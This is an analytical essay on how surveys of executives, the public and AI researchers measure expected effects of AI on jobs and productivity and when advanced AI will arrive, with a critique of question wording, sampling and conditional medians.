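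The researchers asked how AI had affected the number of employees over the past three years and would affect it over the next three. Respondents chose one of five answers: a large increase (over 5%), a small increase, no effect, a small decrease or a large decrease. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%.

More than 90% of executives reported no effect on staff numbers so far. For the next three years, 63% expected none, 18% expected a small decrease and 8% a large one, which leaves about 11% who expected an increase. If nearly all of those increases were small, the average is roughly:

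−(0.18 × 2.5) − (0.08 × 7.5) + (0.11 × 2.5) ≈ −0.8%

This is close to the published −0.7%. More than half of the expected decrease comes from the 8% of firms in the "large" group. The researchers know only that these firms expect to cut more than 5% of their staff. If the cut they expect is 10%, the average becomes about −1.0%, so the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its exact size.

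The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers in December 2025, through a monthly survey of US residents aged 20 to 64.

| Group | Expected effect on jobs over three years | Expected effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | −0.7% | +1.4% |
| British executives | −1.4% | +1.9% |
| US executives | −1.2% | +2.3% |
| US employees | +0.5% | +0.9% |

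The abstract compares the employees' +0.5% with the executives' −0.7% across all four countries. Since all the employees were American, it is fairer to compare them with US executives, which widens the gap to 1.7 points. Both groups expect AI to make firms more productive, but employees expect those firms to employ more people, while executives expect them to employ fewer.

Executives know more about hiring plans than employees do, so their answer deserves more weight as a forecast of what their firms will do. British executives who expected fewer staff said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Employees will notice when a colleague loses a job but may never hear about a vacancy their employer decided not to advertise.

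The Bank of England had asked executives in Britain the same questions between February and April 2025. The average expected effect on jobs was −0.8% then and −1.4% between November 2025 and January 2026. The expected gain in productivity rose from 1.5% to 1.9%. The researchers plan to repeat the questions every six months and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The next round is due between May and July 2026.

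When British executives expect AI to reduce employment by 1.4%, they are estimating the effect of one cause among many, not the total change in employment. In September 2026, the firms on the panel expected their total employment to grow by 0.2% over the following year. The researchers convert their average of −0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. They warn that this omits new firms and any jobs created because higher productivity makes people richer.

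American finance chiefs expect less to happen within a year. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analysed 603 answers to the CFO Survey from 11 November to 16 December 2025, and 145 more from other finance executives. Nearly 60% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and more than 80% expected to do so in 2026. On average, respondents reported that AI had almost no effect on staff numbers in 2025 and expected almost none in 2026, although large companies expected it to reduce theirs by 0.8%.

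This is compatible with the −1.2% that US executives gave Yotzov and colleagues, because those executives were looking three years ahead. Weighting may also matter, because an average weighted by employment gives large companies more influence, and in the CFO Survey large companies were the ones that expected cuts. The finance chiefs also expected the share of routine clerical staff to fall by 2.19% by 2028, with skilled technical staff making up part of the difference.

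The quarterly CFO Survey included special questions on employment in its wave of 18 May to 5 June 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026).

Headlines often come from much smaller surveys. The accountancy firm Deloitte surveyed 66 British finance chiefs between 17 September and 1 October 2026, and 52% expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms*. Only about 26% of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expected a reduction, even over three years. Opinion may have shifted since, but the two groups also differ substantially. More than half of Deloitte's finance chiefs work for companies in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, the indexes of Britain's largest listed firms. Even if Deloitte had picked the companies at random, chance alone could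 move a result based on 66 answers by about 12 points either way. The share of firms expecting a reduction also doesn't show how many jobs are at stake, since a company that plans to lose three people counts the same as one that plans to lose 3,000.

### Whether firms did what they expected

The Census Bureau's question about the next six months allows the most direct check of firms' expectations. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that the share using it by the end of June was in line with that. About 7% were using it in the first quarter, so firms were right to expect growth and roughly right about how much. However, they did no better than a simple rule would have, since Poleg's trend of 4.4 points a year, which he fitted afterwards, also gives about 9% by the middle of the year.

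Firms' forecasts seem to have been right again in 2026. In the Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms were using AI, and Bonney and colleagues report that use was expected to reach 22% within six months. It was no higher than 20% in early May but reached 22% in July.

Because the wording changed, forecasts made before the change cannot be fairly compared with answers given after it. In September 2025, firms said whether they would use AI to produce goods or services by March 2026. By March, the Bureau was asking about all business functions. The old forecasts therefore look far too low against the new series, even if every firm did exactly what it had planned.

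The totals can match perfectly even when many firms' forecasts are wrong. For example, if 90 of 1,000 firms say in January that they will use AI and 90 are using it in June, only 60 firms may be in both groups. In that case, 30 firms dropped their plans and 30 others adopted AI unexpectedly, so the errors cancel out in the totals. The Bureau could check for this by matching each firm's forecast to its later answer, for firms that stay in the survey long enough.

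Yotzov and colleagues matched firms' forecasts to their outcomes, but for ordinary growth in sales and employment, not for the effects of AI. They describe the executives' forecasts as accurate, but the slopes in their charts are only 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. This means that a firm that expected to grow ten percentage points more than another typically grew only about five points more. The forecasts help predict which firms will grow faster, but they overstate the differences. Executives also have long experience of forecasting sales, and hardly any of forecasting how AI will affect their staff numbers.

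So far, firms' expectations about the effects of AI itself can be checked only roughly. In early 2025, British firms expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, which at an even pace would be about 0.2% after nine months. In the winter of 2025–26, firms on the same panel estimated that AI had reduced employment by 0.14% over the previous three years. That is slightly less than an even pace would produce, but most firms probably don't expect an even pace, and the three years don't end until early 2028.

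Firms' expectations about adoption look too cautious, if anything. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI and 75% expected to within the next three years, an increase of six points. In Britain, the share using AI had already risen from 61% to 71% in the previous nine months.

AI's effects are harder to check than its use, because nobody can observe how many people a firm would have employed without AI. Even reports about past effects are therefore estimates, and they can be unreliable. Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. When asked directly, firms said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also calculated the gain from the firms' separate answers about AI's effects on revenue and headcount. For example, if a firm said AI had raised its revenue by 1% and left its headcount unchanged, the calculated gain was 1%. The calculated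 gains were much smaller than the directly reported ones in every major industry.

The researchers suggest that the benefits take time to appear in revenue, or are quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture. Executives who have just paid for AI may also overrate its benefits. Until their estimates agree with the revenue-based figures, a report that "AI raised productivity as expected" will be weak evidence that the forecast was right, because the same people made the forecast and reported the result.

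## How the public is asked

Most members of the public have no expertise comparable to executives' knowledge of their own firms, and many have had little contact with AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in November and December 2024, 48% of a sample of American adults had no experience of robots or AI, not even a conversation about them with a friend.

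Most public surveys ask people how they feel about AI, which is a question people can answer. A few also ask for dates, percentages and probabilities, which are much harder to give. Both kinds of answer depend on how the organisers found their respondents.

### Finding the respondents

In a *probability-based panel*, the organisers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses, and nobody can volunteer to join. Pew's American Trends Panel works this way. Until June 2024 its members answered only online, and Pew gave tablets and data plans to those without internet at home. Since then it has also interviewed some members by telephone. Including people who are rarely online matters in a survey about AI, because they probably use AI less than others do.

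Random selection also lets Pew calculate how much chance could have affected its results. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for the 3,488 adults who answered between 22 and 28 June 2026. The margin doesn't include any error that arises because people who declined to join the panel may think differently from those who accepted.

The Sentience Institute uses matched online samples for AIMS. Survey companies such as Ipsos and Dynata keep large pools of people, most of whom signed up themselves. For each wave, the companies recruit about 1,100 adults whose mix of age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income resembles the census, and the institute uses weights to remove the small remaining differences. This method leaves room for a long questionnaire on unusual subjects, such as whether torturing a robot is wrong. But matching has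 the same weakness as raking, because people who like answering online surveys may also be more relaxed about technology, and census totals don't show whether they are.

For LEAP's public group, the Forecasting Research Institute first invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in its earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a platform where people answer surveys for pay. Murphy and colleagues call them "highly-engaged" because those studies had required a lot of effort over several weeks. Too few Republicans over 50 and people with no degree beyond high school replied, so the institute recruited more of both. It then used raking to weight the answers of the roughly 1,400 participants to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, household income, education and party.

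Members of LEAP's public group have done more than most Americans would. They signed up to a survey platform, stayed with a demanding project for weeks and then agreed to answer more questions every month for $8 a survey. The median member spends 29 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as Pew allows for its own. In the first three waves, the group wrote roughly a million words of explanation. Its members also read the same background notes as the experts, so after a few waves they have probably thought more about the future of AI than most Americans. Their weighted answers are best read as an estimate of what Americans would say if they were unusually patient and had read some background material first.

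An experiment with AIMS suggests that weighting can't make such a group representative of the public. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the questionnaire to their usual matched sample of 1,099 people and to 1,510 people recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, another platform that pays respondents. They weighted both sets of answers to the census, but the two samples still differed on 82% of the items by more than chance would explain. In the usual sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific.

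Among Prolific's users, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. But differences in background and experience of AI accounted for only 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, and 8% of the gap in caution about sentient AI. On four other measures, including how threatening people found AI, the gap would have been even larger if the two samples had had the same background and experience. Prolific's users therefore differed from the usual sample in some way the researchers hadn't measured.

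This doesn't show which way LEAP's results are skewed, if at all, because its members come from a different platform and make forecasts as well as judging AI. It also doesn't prove that the usual AIMS sample is right, since that sample also consists largely of volunteers. But the AIMS sample is more believable than the Prolific one because it is closer to the census on education and income. In a reply under the forum copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, one of the team estimated that the matched AIMS sample costs 40–50% more than Prolific and takes about twice as long to collect.

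### Pew's question on concern and excitement

Pew has the longest consistent series on how Americans feel about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half the respondents see "concerned" first and half see "excited" first, so that the order doesn't favour either answer.

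| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
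| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn tasks people normally do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped the explanation in 2022 and the share who were more concerned hardly changed, so the new wording probably made little difference.

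Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people tried a capable chatbot for the first time in the following months. The timing suggests a connection, although the survey can't prove one. Chatbots also changed what "AI in daily life" refers to. In 2021 many people would have thought of voice assistants and film recommendations, and some of those who are worried now may not have changed their minds about these.

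Concern has moved in opposite directions in two age groups since 2023, but the changes nearly cancel out in the national total, which has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) focuses on adults under 30, among whom concern rose from 42% to 55% in three years. Over the same period, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell in every wave, from 59% to 47%. Results for a single age group are noisier than the total, but chance alone is unlikely to produce changes this large.

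### When AIMS respondents expect AGI

AIMS is one of the few surveys that ask ordinary Americans when advanced AI will arrive. Its main waves took place in 2021, 2023 and late 2024. The Sentience Institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but the 2024 wave is the latest with published results.

The questions about AGI come from an earlier, one-off supplement that 1,099 adults answered between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis 2023) gives the wording. Each question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think". One asked when "the first artificial general intelligence" would be created, and two others used "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence" instead. The researchers left these terms undefined because they wanted to see how people responded to the words themselves.

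The median answers were two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* interprets these figures as meaning that the public expects "general" AI first. Few specialists would put the three in that order, because they generally use AGI to mean something close to human-level AI and superintelligence to mean something well beyond it. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT in 2023 might reasonably have thought that a program able to discuss any subject was already "general", or soon would be. The two-year median is therefore poor evidence that Americans expected machines to match human workers by 2025.

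The medians also leave out everyone who said the technology would never exist. Suppose seven people answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 years, "never" and "never". Without the last two, the median is five years. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is 20 years. LEAP's date for AGI is also conditional, but LEAP reports how likely the panelists think the condition is. A median from AIMS should likewise be reported with the share who said "never".

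AIMS asks directly whether sentient AIs already exist and whether AIs could ever be sentient. It defines a sentient AI as one that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In the late 2024 wave, 17% of the matched sample thought such AIs already existed, 45% thought they didn't and 38% weren't sure. Asked whether AIs could ever be sentient, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. Across its waves, AIMS has found that the public expects sentient AI, as well as AGI and superintelligence, within two to five years. The forecast for sentient AI is less confident than it sounds, because many people doubt that sentient AI is possible or have no opinion.

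### Asking non-specialists for numbers

LEAP tries to avoid the problem of unfamiliar terms by describing each outcome precisely. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked when an AI system would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute based the question on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The public's median answer was 2037. Almost any definition of AGI requires far more than success at these tasks, yet AIMS respondents had expected AGI by about 2025. Americans are unlikely to have become that much more sceptical in three years. The two surveys reached different people, but most of the gap between their results probably comes from asking about a measurable task instead of an undefined term.

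Even precise questions can produce inconsistent forecasts. LEAP's public group also forecast how long a task AI would manage at the same success rate by the end of 2026. Its median was three hours, double the record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. At that pace, even without acceleration, AI would reach eight hours in 2029, but the group's median forecast was 2037. The two medians may come from different people, and the experts' answers show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. One likely explanation is that people based their short-range answers on the figure on the screen and their long-range answers on a general feeling that big advances take a long time.

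If so, the forecasts depend heavily on the figure people are shown. The institute asked about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, and showed everyone a past figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure implies about 4%. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%, and it might well have been higher if people had started from 4%. People can also misread a question that has been carefully explained. The institute had to drop one about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

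Round numbers are also hard to interpret. People asked to guess a number of years often say five, ten or twenty, and some say 50% when they have no idea how likely something is. The public's median forecast for the best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was exactly 50%, which could be a considered estimate or a default guess.

Rounding also makes a median bad at tracking gradual change. If 52 of 100 people say five years and 48 say ten, the median is five. If three of the 52 switch to ten in the next wave, the median doubles. A far larger shift leaves the median at five if fewer than half the respondents end up saying ten. The mean would change in both cases, but it is too sensitive to extreme answers.

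Some respondents also put little thought into their answers. To catch people who weren't reading, the 2023 AIMS supplement hid an instruction to choose "Agree" inside a long sentence about the history of robots. When it asked which AI companies and products people had heard of, it included invented names, such as Talos Systems, to see how many people would claim to know them. LEAP excluded 35 members of the public (2.5%) for low effort, compared with 0.5% of the experts.

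Murphy and colleagues tested whether low effort or poor understanding could explain why LEAP's public group mostly expects slower progress than the experts. Some members of the group had accuracy scores from other forecasting studies. For each LEAP question, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these members' scores and their forecasts. The correlation would be 1 if forecasts always rose as past accuracy worsened, −1 if they always fell, and about 0 if the two were unrelated.

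Every correlation fell between −0.2 and 0.27, and the largest corresponds to about 7% of the variation in the ranking of people's forecasts. People with poor records expected faster progress on drug discovery, famous unsolved mathematics problems and driverless taxis. They also expected faster growth in AI's electricity use, but less growth in AI investment and the use of AI companions. The researchers concluded that neither good nor poor forecasters systematically expected more progress.

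Poor forecasters expected faster progress on four of the questions. Leaving these people out would make the public look slightly more cautious on those questions, so they can't explain its slower forecasts. The test is less informative about the wider public because everyone in the group had already finished at least one demanding project. Its "poor" forecasters are therefore mostly people who tried and did badly. Someone who clicks through a survey at random would probably never have been invited.

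### What attitude questions add

People who make the same forecast can feel differently about it. A translator and the owner of an export business may both expect AI to do most translation by 2035, but the translator may dread this while the exporter looks forward to it. LEAP would record the same date for both, but Pew's question could put them in opposite groups. Their feelings are a better guide to how they will vote on regulating AI, or whether they will want it in their children's school, than their forecasts are.

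The Forecasting Research Institute put both kinds of question to the same people in LEAP's eighth wave. It asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The public's average was 7.25, a fairly modest forecast. But only 42% thought AI would have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, and two thirds expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

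Six weeks later, Pew found that 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned. The surveys used different samples, but both results could hold for the same sample. People can expect AI to do the country more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited about it, especially if they think their own job is at risk.

Some questions fall between a forecast and an attitude. Pew asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, and 71% said fewer in June 2026, up from 64% in August 2024. Almost anyone can answer this, and people who don't know can say so, as 14% did. But someone who expects AI to eliminate 100,000 jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects it to eliminate 50 million. The seven-point rise shows that more people expect losses, but not whether they expect bigger ones. The AIMS supplement has a similar limitation in its question about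 whether people agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Some may agree because they think the chance is 90%, and others because they think it is 10% and find that alarmingly high.

Attitude questions can be ambiguous too. The 37% who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited may include people with strong hopes and strong fears, as well as people who hardly care. Answers can also depend on what people read just beforehand. The AIMS supplement asked about a six-month pause in some AI development in two ways, once after describing technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" and once after describing critics' claims that AI research could bring enormous benefits. If a survey used only one of these introductions, readers could mistake its effect for public opinion.

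## How the definition and form of a question move the date

Specialists' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, ESPAI's date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In December 2024, the dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should hold much the same views, and the gap must come from the questions.

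### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as unaided machines beating human workers on quality and cost at every task, and full automation as their doing so in every occupation. For both questions, respondents are supposed to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to judge what machines could do, even if nobody has put them to use.

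Read strictly, these definitions imply the opposite order. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, choosing treatments and operating. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job and in every other job. Full automation could therefore arrive at the same time as HLMI or a little before it, but not decades later.

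The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. (The 2022 figure uses 2060 as the HLMI date. AI Impacts first published it as 2059 and later corrected its data and code.) The narrowing since 2022 is less significant than it looks, because both dates have also moved closer to the present. Measured from the time of each survey, researchers put full automation 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, and about four times as far away in 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says its researchers don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio they were still unsure after the 2024 survey.

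One possibility is that people don't think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. "Task" may suggest short, self-contained work, like translating a page, while "occupation" suggests years of varied work. When AI Impacts tested its questions, it suspected that some people think about physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. It also suspected that some take full automation to mean that machines have replaced people, despite the instruction.

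Physical work is probably not the main reason researchers expect full automation so late. In 2023, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, but a 50% chance of full automation only within 93 years. AI Impacts also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the five most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare, management, and the arts and media, and none was a manual trade. Many AI researchers evidently think work like their own will be among the hardest to automate.

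That request to name a difficult occupation may explain part of the gap. Before the full-automation question, respondents say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a difficult occupation and give a date for it. Someone who has just written 2090 for mathematicians can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. People who get the HLMI question aren't asked about specific occupations first and may overlook the hardest cases. If so, the later date is better considered. The examples could also have made full automation seem more remote than respondents believed. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving a random group the final question without the ones before it.

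A separate calculation gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. But this estimate is for a typical area of AI, and both HLMI and full automation require even the slowest area to reach human level.

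The instructions also differ. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war or a collapse in research funding should therefore give a later date for full automation. To explain the whole gap, though, researchers would have to be extremely pessimistic. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, shows that under AI Impacts' own method the chance of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110. The chance of full automation reaches only 50% at about that time. If the two targets are the same event and the only difference is a possible disruption, then:

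80% × (1 − chance of disruption) = 50%

The chance of a disruption that keeps AI from arriving by then would have to be about 38%. For earlier years, it would have to be even higher. HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, but full automation doesn't reach 20% until 2051, so the chance that disruption delays AI past the middle of the century would have to be at least 60%. Some researchers may believe that, but it is hard to believe that this is the typical view.

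The remaining explanation is that most respondents have no settled date in mind. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the survey, that many of these experts had built a vision program or a robot arm and may never have considered when machines would match people at everything. They would have had to answer on the spot, and people who do that are easily influenced by small changes in wording.

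The answers fit this account. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. Such round numbers suggest a rough sense of "very far away" more than a calculation.

Respondents also gave inconsistent answers on extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. A different group was asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

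The run of questions about occupations probably pushes people towards a later date more easily when they have no firm date in mind. Neither the questions nor the unsettled opinions explain how far apart the dates for HLMI and full automation should be, and it would be a mistake to treat the HLMI date as the real forecast and the full automation date as an oddity.

Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, had earlier done the same. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described its own headline date as "biasedly" leaving out the answers on full automation.

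Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions, with equal weight, into one forecast. With his preferred way of averaging, the 2023 answers give a 50% chance by 2073. He expects readers to remember only one number, and thinks that publishing two lets them pick whichever suits them. A combined date is reasonable if both questions measure the same belief with different errors. But if researchers consider jobs harder to automate than tasks, 2073 isn't their forecast for either. Publishing both dates together is safer, at least until somebody finds out why they differ.

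### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

AI Impacts also asks each of these questions in two forms. Half of the respondents get *fixed probabilities* and say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half get *fixed years* and say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For full automation, the last period is 50 years instead of 40.

A person with a firm view would give matching answers to both forms of the question. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. AI Impacts gives each person only one form, to avoid confusion, but it assigns the forms at random, so the two groups should agree on average.

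Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed 2023 answers show that, among respondents asked for years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. For full automation, the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The table below compares these answers with those of respondents who were asked for chances. Where a year falls between two medians, the figure is calculated as if the chance rose evenly between them.

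| Target and period, from 2023 | Chance implied by people asked for years | Median answer of people asked for the chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 23% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 77% | 50% |
| Full automation within 50 years | 23% | 10% |

AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and averaged them. Among people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, the average gave a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years from 2023). Among people asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, it gave a 50% chance by 2057 (34 years). The published date of 2047 combines the two.

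Asking for chances rather than years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and it does so for single occupations. Half of the researchers asked for chances about retail salespeople gave machines at least a 50% chance of being able to do the job by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for years expected machines to reach a 50% chance sooner.

Nobody has established why this happens, but respondents may take the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone who reads "within 10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that 40 years is a long time for this technology, start with a low chance for the first period and leave room for it to rise. If respondents must instead name the year for a 10% chance, they have to imagine AI arriving surprisingly soon, which could make an early date seem more natural for the 50% chance too.

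AI Impacts doesn't know which form gives more accurate forecasts, so it weights them equally. This is a sensible precaution. A survey using only one form could report a date 17 years earlier or later from the same researchers. The effects of form and definition also add up. Depending on which version they got, the typical respondent in 2023 gave human-level AI either a 50% chance within 20 years or a 10% chance within 50 years.

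### What LEAP's experts meant by AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI in much more detail for LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. An AGI must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

If an accountant has 20 such tasks, the system must do at least 18 of them better than an accountant who outperforms 90% of the profession. If the accountant costs $60 an hour, the system can cost up to $300 for the same amount of work. It doesn't have to do physical work, such as carrying boxes of files. A system that passes this test for accountants, lawyers and software engineers but fails it for, say, head teachers isn't AGI.

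The word "every" makes the definition demanding. Suppose there are 100 non-physical occupations, each with a 99% chance of meeting the standard by some date. If those chances were independent, the chance that all 100 would meet it by then would be about 37% (0.99^100). The real chance would be higher, because a system that can do one office job can probably do many others, but the last few occupations could still delay AGI for a long time.

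The panel's other answers show how much the date depends on what is being forecast. In the same wave, the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and 2050 for AGI. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and 2047. Both groups thus placed AGI about two decades after the software milestone, which is consistent because long programming tasks are a small part of office work.

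LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, eight years later than the 2042 that ESPAI's respondents had given for HLMI about sixteen months before, even though AGI as LEAP defines it is in most ways an easier target. HLMI includes physical tasks, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's definition is stricter in only a few respects. The system must be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible, and it must beat a 90th-percentile professional, while AI Impacts doesn't specify how good the "human workers" are. The panels contain different people, so the comparison can't show how either group would answer the other's question. It does show that readers can't put dates from different surveys in order just by judging which definition sounds harder.

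LEAP's panelists gave years for AGI. In ESPAI, respondents who were asked for years gave earlier dates than those who were asked for the chance by a given year. If the form of the question affects LEAP's panelists in the same way, asking them for the chance of AGI by 2050 might have produced an even later forecast.

Short descriptions of a long definition can also mislead. In a footnote to its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This omits the full definition's cost limit and replaces its 90th-percentile professional with the best human, a much higher standard in fields such as mathematics. The full definition, in the main text, is the better guide to what panelists were forecasting.

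A looser definition can lead respondents to say that AGI already exists instead of forecasting when it will arrive. The definition in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 did not include the phrase "every occupation", a percentage or a limit on cost. Respondents had to decide for themselves how wide a range of tasks AGI should cover, and more than a fifth thought it already existed.

### Why a conditional median comes early

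LEAP's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave this a median chance of 80%. Panelists gave the 2050 and 2047 dates in answer to a second question, about when it would happen if it did, so these dates are *conditional medians*. They exclude every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or never comes, leaving only those in which it arrives relatively soon.

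To find the overall chance of AGI by a given year, multiply the conditional chance by the chance that the condition holds:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

An expert who gave exactly these median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%. The *unconditional median*, the year in which the overall chance reaches 50%, is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 50% / 80% = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so if the chance rises evenly between those years, the date is 2057 or 2058. Ignoring the condition makes AGI seem seven or eight years closer.

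The size of this effect depends on how likely the expert thinks AGI is to arrive before 2100. With the same conditional dates, an expert who gave it a 90% chance would have an unconditional median of about 2053, and one who gave it a 70% chance would have a median of about 2063. An expert who put the chance below 50% would have no unconditional median this century, but could still have answered "2050" to LEAP's second question.

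This calculation treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them. Panelists who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may or may not also expect it later if it does arrive. To get a proper unconditional median, the institute would have to combine each panelist's two answers and then take the median of the results. The approximate date is still a fairer summary than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

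AI Impacts doesn't ask ESPAI respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive, so a researcher who thinks it never will has to enter a very large number of years. A few evidently do, as the means in Adamczewski's tables are far higher than the medians. The median time until a 50% chance of HLMI is 20 years and the mean is 1,310, while for full automation the median is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000.

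The HLMI date is also conditional, because it assumes no major disruption to science. AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents how likely that assumption is, so the date can't be corrected for it as LEAP's can. The unconditional date would be later than 2042 if researchers think a disruption would delay HLMI. Removing LEAP's condition widens the gap between the two surveys from eight years to about fifteen, although the gap would be smaller if the HLMI date could be corrected too.

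### Keeping the words while their meaning changes

AI Impacts kept the wording of its two puzzling questions after 2016 because changing it would have prevented comparison with earlier answers, as happened when the Census Bureau changed the AI question it asks American businesses. Readers can therefore compare each question's dates from one wave to the next, although nobody can explain the gap between the two questions' dates.

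A question's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. Alexander's example, from the survey's list of narrower tasks, is playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals, including a former champion, and the three judges Alexander cites agreed that it had met the standard. AI Impacts still kept the question in its 2022 survey to match the 2016 list, and the median respondent expected the achievement in 2027.

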